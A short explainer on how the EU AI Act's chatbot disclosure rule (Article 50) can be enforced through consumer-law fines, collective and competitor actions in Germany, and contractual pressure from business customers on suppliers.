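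An unlabelled advert can also mislead customers about a product, which could breach the rules on unfair practices. When consumer authorities in several countries act together against a widespread breach of those rules, the maximum fine must be at least 4 per cent of the company's turnover in those countries. If the retailer sells €500 million worth of clothes there, the maximum must be at least €20 million.

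Private claims do not depend on whether a country has appointed an AI authority. EU law lets consumer organisations enforce the AI Act through collective actions. In Germany, competitors and trade associations can demand that a company stop breaking rules on market conduct, and go to court if it refuses. Article 50 may well count as such a rule, but no court appears to have decided this yet. German law limits the legal costs that competitors can recover when they complain about missing information online, which makes mass warning letters less profitable.

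### Pressure from customers

Business customers can act faster than an authority. If a supplier's chatbot stops identifying itself as an AI, a retailer that uses it can demand a repair, withhold payment or end the contract, provided that it negotiated those terms. If the contract itself requires the notice to appear, the retailer does not have to prove a breach of the Act.

For a small supplier, losing customers may be a larger threat than a fine. A supplier with a turnover of €20 million faces a fine of at most €600,000, but losing customers who account for 4 per cent of its sales would cost it €800,000 in revenue every year.
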